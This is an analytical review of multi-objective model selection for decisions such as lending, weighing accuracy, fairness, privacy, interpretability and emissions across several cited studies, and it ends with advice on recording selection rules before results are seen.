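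| Dataset | Most accurate: accuracy, gap | Smallest gap: accuracy, gap | Equal importance: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.1%, 16.7 points | 76.7%, 0 | 76.7%, 0 |
| COMPAS | 67.1%, 9.5 points | 46.0%, 0 | 61.4%, 0.7 points |
| Bar exam results | 94.9%, 0.3 points | 94.6%, 0 | 94.6%, 0 |
| Loan default | 99.9%, 1.3 points | 74.5%, 0 | 84.8%, 0.03 points |
| Hospital survival | 97.7%, 2.6 points | 25.5%, 0 | 95.6%, 0.5 points |

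Several of the models with no gap probably make the same prediction for everyone. On Adult, a model that always predicted a low income would also score about 76.7%. The hospital model is right only 25.5% of the time, and reversing all its predictions would raise that to 74.5% while leaving the gap at zero. A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded it.

The equal-importance rule led to sensible choices on COMPAS and the hospital data. But on Adult it selected a model that had probably learned nothing. On the loan data it gave up 15 points of accuracy to close a 1.3-point gap and save about a quarter of a gram of carbon dioxide, although few people would consider those three things equally important.

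The rule also leaves out privacy and interpretability, two of the four qualities in the framework's name. FPIG does score interpretability, but only by type of model, so a decision tree with two questions gets the same rating as one with thousands of branches.

A second part of FPIG predicts each candidate model's accuracy, disparity and emissions before training, and drops the models likely to miss the user's minimum standards. The predictions explained about 70% of the variation in accuracy and emissions but only 38% of the variation in disparity. They may be good enough to avoid wasting electricity, but a lender that used them to screen for fairness could easily discard its fairest model.

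Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, compare whole sets of models, such as all those that one training method produces. They score each set on five measures:

- hypervolume, the volume of possible outcomes that at least one model in the set matches or beats, measured from a worst-case point
- the number of models that no other model in the set dominates
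- the share of the set that those models make up
- how evenly they are spaced
- how wide a range they cover

Özbulak and colleagues plot the five scores on a radar chart, which has one spoke for each, and use the area inside the shape as an overall score. They compared two systems on each of three collections of medical images. For diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays, the same system had the larger area and the larger hypervolume. For glaucoma, one system had the larger hypervolume (0.76 against 0.73) and the other had the larger area (0.35 against 0.28). They preferred the system with the larger area, although they describe hypervolume as the more reliable measure.

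The area is a poor basis for a decision because it depends on the order of the spokes. The shape is made up of triangles, and the size of each depends on the product of two neighbouring scores. For the chest X-rays, the published order gives areas of 0.29 and 0.26. If the same scores are arranged in the order number, range, hypervolume, evenness and share, the areas become about 0.25 and 0.26, and the other system has the larger area. The chart may still help people see how two systems differ, but someone who needs a single model has to look at the individual models. One of the glaucoma models had no disparity and 54% accuracy, the same scores as a rule that diagnoses the disease in everyone.

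*A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) presents ManyFairHPO, a tool that varies the settings of ordinary models to find the frontier for predictive performance and four fairness measures at once. The people responsible for the choice then examine the conflicts between measures, agree on weights, and choose the model with the best weighted sum.

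On five datasets, this single search found frontiers almost as good as those from separate searches for each fairness measure, with a quarter as many runs. The team also compared it with exponentiated gradient reduction, the energy-intensive mitigation method that De Martino and colleagues tested. ManyFairHPO won all ten trials in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model type for demographic parity, and in 7 for equalised odds. However, it had an advantage because it could try 1,000 configurations, while the team applied exponentiated gradient reduction only to the most accurate configuration.

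The conflicts between fairness measures varied widely across datasets. On Adult, random forests chosen for individual fairness did much worse on equal opportunity than those chosen for equal opportunity. On COMPAS, a search for demographic parity happened to find models that did better on equal opportunity than those found by a search for equal opportunity.

In the team's case study, an imaginary university and its equality committee choose a model for law school admissions. They begin with equal weights on performance and demographic parity. They compare a model chosen for demographic parity, which accepts 13% of black applicants, with one chosen for individual fairness, which accepts 8%. They then move some of the weight from demographic parity to individual fairness because they worry that less qualified students will struggle and reinforce prejudice.

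The case study shows that a discussion can go wrong even with good information. By the study's figures, 3 of every 5 extra black applicants whom the first model accepted were qualified. The committee heard about the risk of admitting the other two but, as far as the account of its reasoning shows, gave no weight to the three who would lose their places. No applicant took part in the discussion, and no one considered the choice from an applicant's point of view.

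### Privacy as a further criterion

A trained model can leak information about the people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone works out whether a particular person's record was used. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one person's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

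P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If δ is negligible, one person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely when ε = 0.5. When ε = 10, the weakest protection in the FPIG tests, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little.

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding noise, which can distort results much more for small groups than for large ones. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, review evidence that it lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups. They also cite an analysis of its use in the 2020 US census, which found that it reduced the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. A community can lose funding for a road or a school because of such errors.

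Efforts to improve fairness can weaken privacy in turn. A fairness constraint can give the records of a minority group more influence over the model, which makes those records easier to detect. Yaghini and colleagues studied a method that discards training records until the groups have similar outcomes. One person's record can then affect which other records stay in, so the guarantee weakens. They prove that ε grows by a factor of at most

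K = 2 + ⌈2γ/(1 − γ)⌉

where γ is the permitted gap and the brackets mean rounding up. For a gap of 5 points, K is 3, so a method that promised ε = 1 now promises only ε = 3. Adjusting the outputs of a model that is already private avoids this extra loss.

Datta and colleagues also report an impossibility theorem. If δ is zero, a method that guarantees exact demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds can produce only a trivial classifier. This is because changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size. By the inequality above, a model that could result from one dataset could then result from every dataset of that size, including some on which it is unfair. Only a model that ignores its inputs is fair on all of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a small gap between groups, which is all most lenders would hope for.

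The FPIG results seem to show the opposite, since trials with stronger privacy tended to have smaller gaps. On the loan data, however, the fairest model had no privacy protection, which contradicts Pagliari and colleagues' conclusion that the fairest models were always more private. Privacy also lowered accuracy. A model that learns less about people may make more uniform predictions, which narrows the gap in positive decisions even if errors for a small group increase. A lender therefore has to test how privacy affects the measure of disparity it has chosen.

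Sometimes privacy rules prevent that test. Datta and colleagues note that US credit law restricts the collection of demographic data, so a lender may not know which groups its applicants belong to.

### Objections to adding criteria

The most practical objection is that more criteria give a firm more ways to justify the model it already wanted. The lender could defend any of the five models in its table. A is the most accurate, B has the smallest mean gap, C has the smallest high-end gap, D has the smallest mean gap of the readable models, and E is the most consistent.

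Adding criteria can give a firm more room to justify the model it prefers, but using only two doesn't remove that risk. Simson and colleagues showed how far a fairness score can move when an analyst changes the groups or the test data. The risk also depends on how the firm uses an added criterion, since a minimum standard can only rule models out, while a criterion that can be traded off against the others gives the firm more room to argue for its choice.

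The lender can also check how much the weights matter. E beats D whatever weights the lender gives to the high-end gap, unstable decisions and readability. C beats B whenever a point of the gap counts for more than about 0.03 points of accuracy. This leaves A, C and E as the main candidates, and a firm that chose B or D would have to explain why.

Datta and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that the measures are poor proxies for the values they stand for. Differential privacy, for instance, does not address whether a company should have collected the data at all. They also cite a study in which people who better understood demographic parity liked it less. Adding columns for more measures could therefore make a decision look careful without improving it.

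There is good reason to distrust numbers that stand in for hard-to-measure values, but leaving those values out gives them no weight. The lender can test a proxy against what it is supposed to represent. For example, if the table lists a model as readable, the lender could ask loan officers to explain 20 refusals and see whether the applicants understand what they would need to change. If the applicants don't, the model shouldn't get credit for readability.

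Yaghini and colleagues complain that weights hide political choices, but so does every other rule. Setting a limit of 7 points instead of 8 decides between C and E, just as a weight can. Equal weights are not neutral either, as the quarter-gram of carbon dioxide shows. It helps to state the choice in ordinary units. An applicant who learns nothing from "Readability has a weight of 0.2" can still disagree with "we would accept 8 more mistakes per 1,000 people to have a model we can explain."

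### Who should set the priorities

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to choose between competing goals for automated decisions. Each person considered one setting. The results for three of the four settings were:

| Share who preferred | Mortgages | Hiring | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 75% | 68% | 80% |
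| Fairness over hiding whose records trained the system | 40% | 76% | 63% |
| Fairness over hiding the make-up of the training data | 43% | 67% | 73% |
| Fairness over protection from tampering | 33% | 51% | 40% |

Participants' choice between fairness and privacy reversed between the mortgage and hiring settings, so a single set of weights for all uses would be hard to defend. But the settings also differed in what a leak would reveal, which was membership of a minority group for mortgages and a criminal record for hiring. Some participants thought an employer should know about a criminal record anyway.

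The preference for accuracy over fairness is much weaker evidence than it looks. Participants chose between a system that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct and one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect, with two options in between. Real choices are seldom so extreme. The lender's Model C is only 1.2 points less accurate than A, and its mean gap is 9 points smaller. Hair colour also lacks the history of discrimination attached to race and sex. Bosri and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, and they acknowledge that "favouring" one group sounds milder than disadvantaging another, although the effect is much the same.

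Some participants accepted bias because most people would still get correct results. That is a reason not to set a minimum fairness standard by majority vote, since the people it protects may be a minority. Legislators and regulators are better placed to set the standard, and courts can then enforce it. Yaghini and colleagues compare such a standard to limits on vehicle emissions.

Above the minimum, the lender can reasonably decide how much profit or accuracy to give up. Applicants should have a say when the choice is between different harms to them, such as a less accurate decision or one that nobody can explain. Engineers should report what is possible and what each option would involve, but they have no special authority over how much weight each criterion gets.

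The people consulted should also be able to reject using a model at all. In the mortgage setting, 72.5% of participants found human decisions acceptable, compared with 46.2% for automated ones.

### What to put in writing before seeing the results

A lender that writes down its rule early has less opportunity to adjust it to suit the results. But Robertson and colleagues point out that people often can't set sensible limits until they know what is achievable. The lender can resolve this by exploring the frontier on one part of its data, agreeing on a rule, and then applying the rule to a part that nobody has used. Özbulak and colleagues similarly distinguish choosing models on validation data from choosing them after seeing the test results.

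Before it opens the final data, the lender should record:

1. each criterion, the reason for including it, and exactly how to measure it, including the groups, the decision threshold and the number of retrainings
2. the minimum standards, and who set them
3. the rule for choosing among the models that pass, with any tolerances or prices in ordinary units
4. which models and mitigation methods it will try, and how much computing it will spend on each
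5. who makes the final decision, whom they consulted, and what happens if no model passes

For the five models, the written rule might be to choose the model with the fewest unstable decisions among those with a high-end gap of at most 8 points and accuracy within 2 points of the best. C and E meet both limits, and E has fewer unstable decisions, so the lender would choose E. If the lender later prefers C, it can still change the rule, but it should record the change, the reason and who approved it.

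The lender should also keep the results for the models it rejected. Without them, a regulator or applicant cannot tell whether a fairer model was available or whether the lender changed its standards after seeing which model would be chosen.
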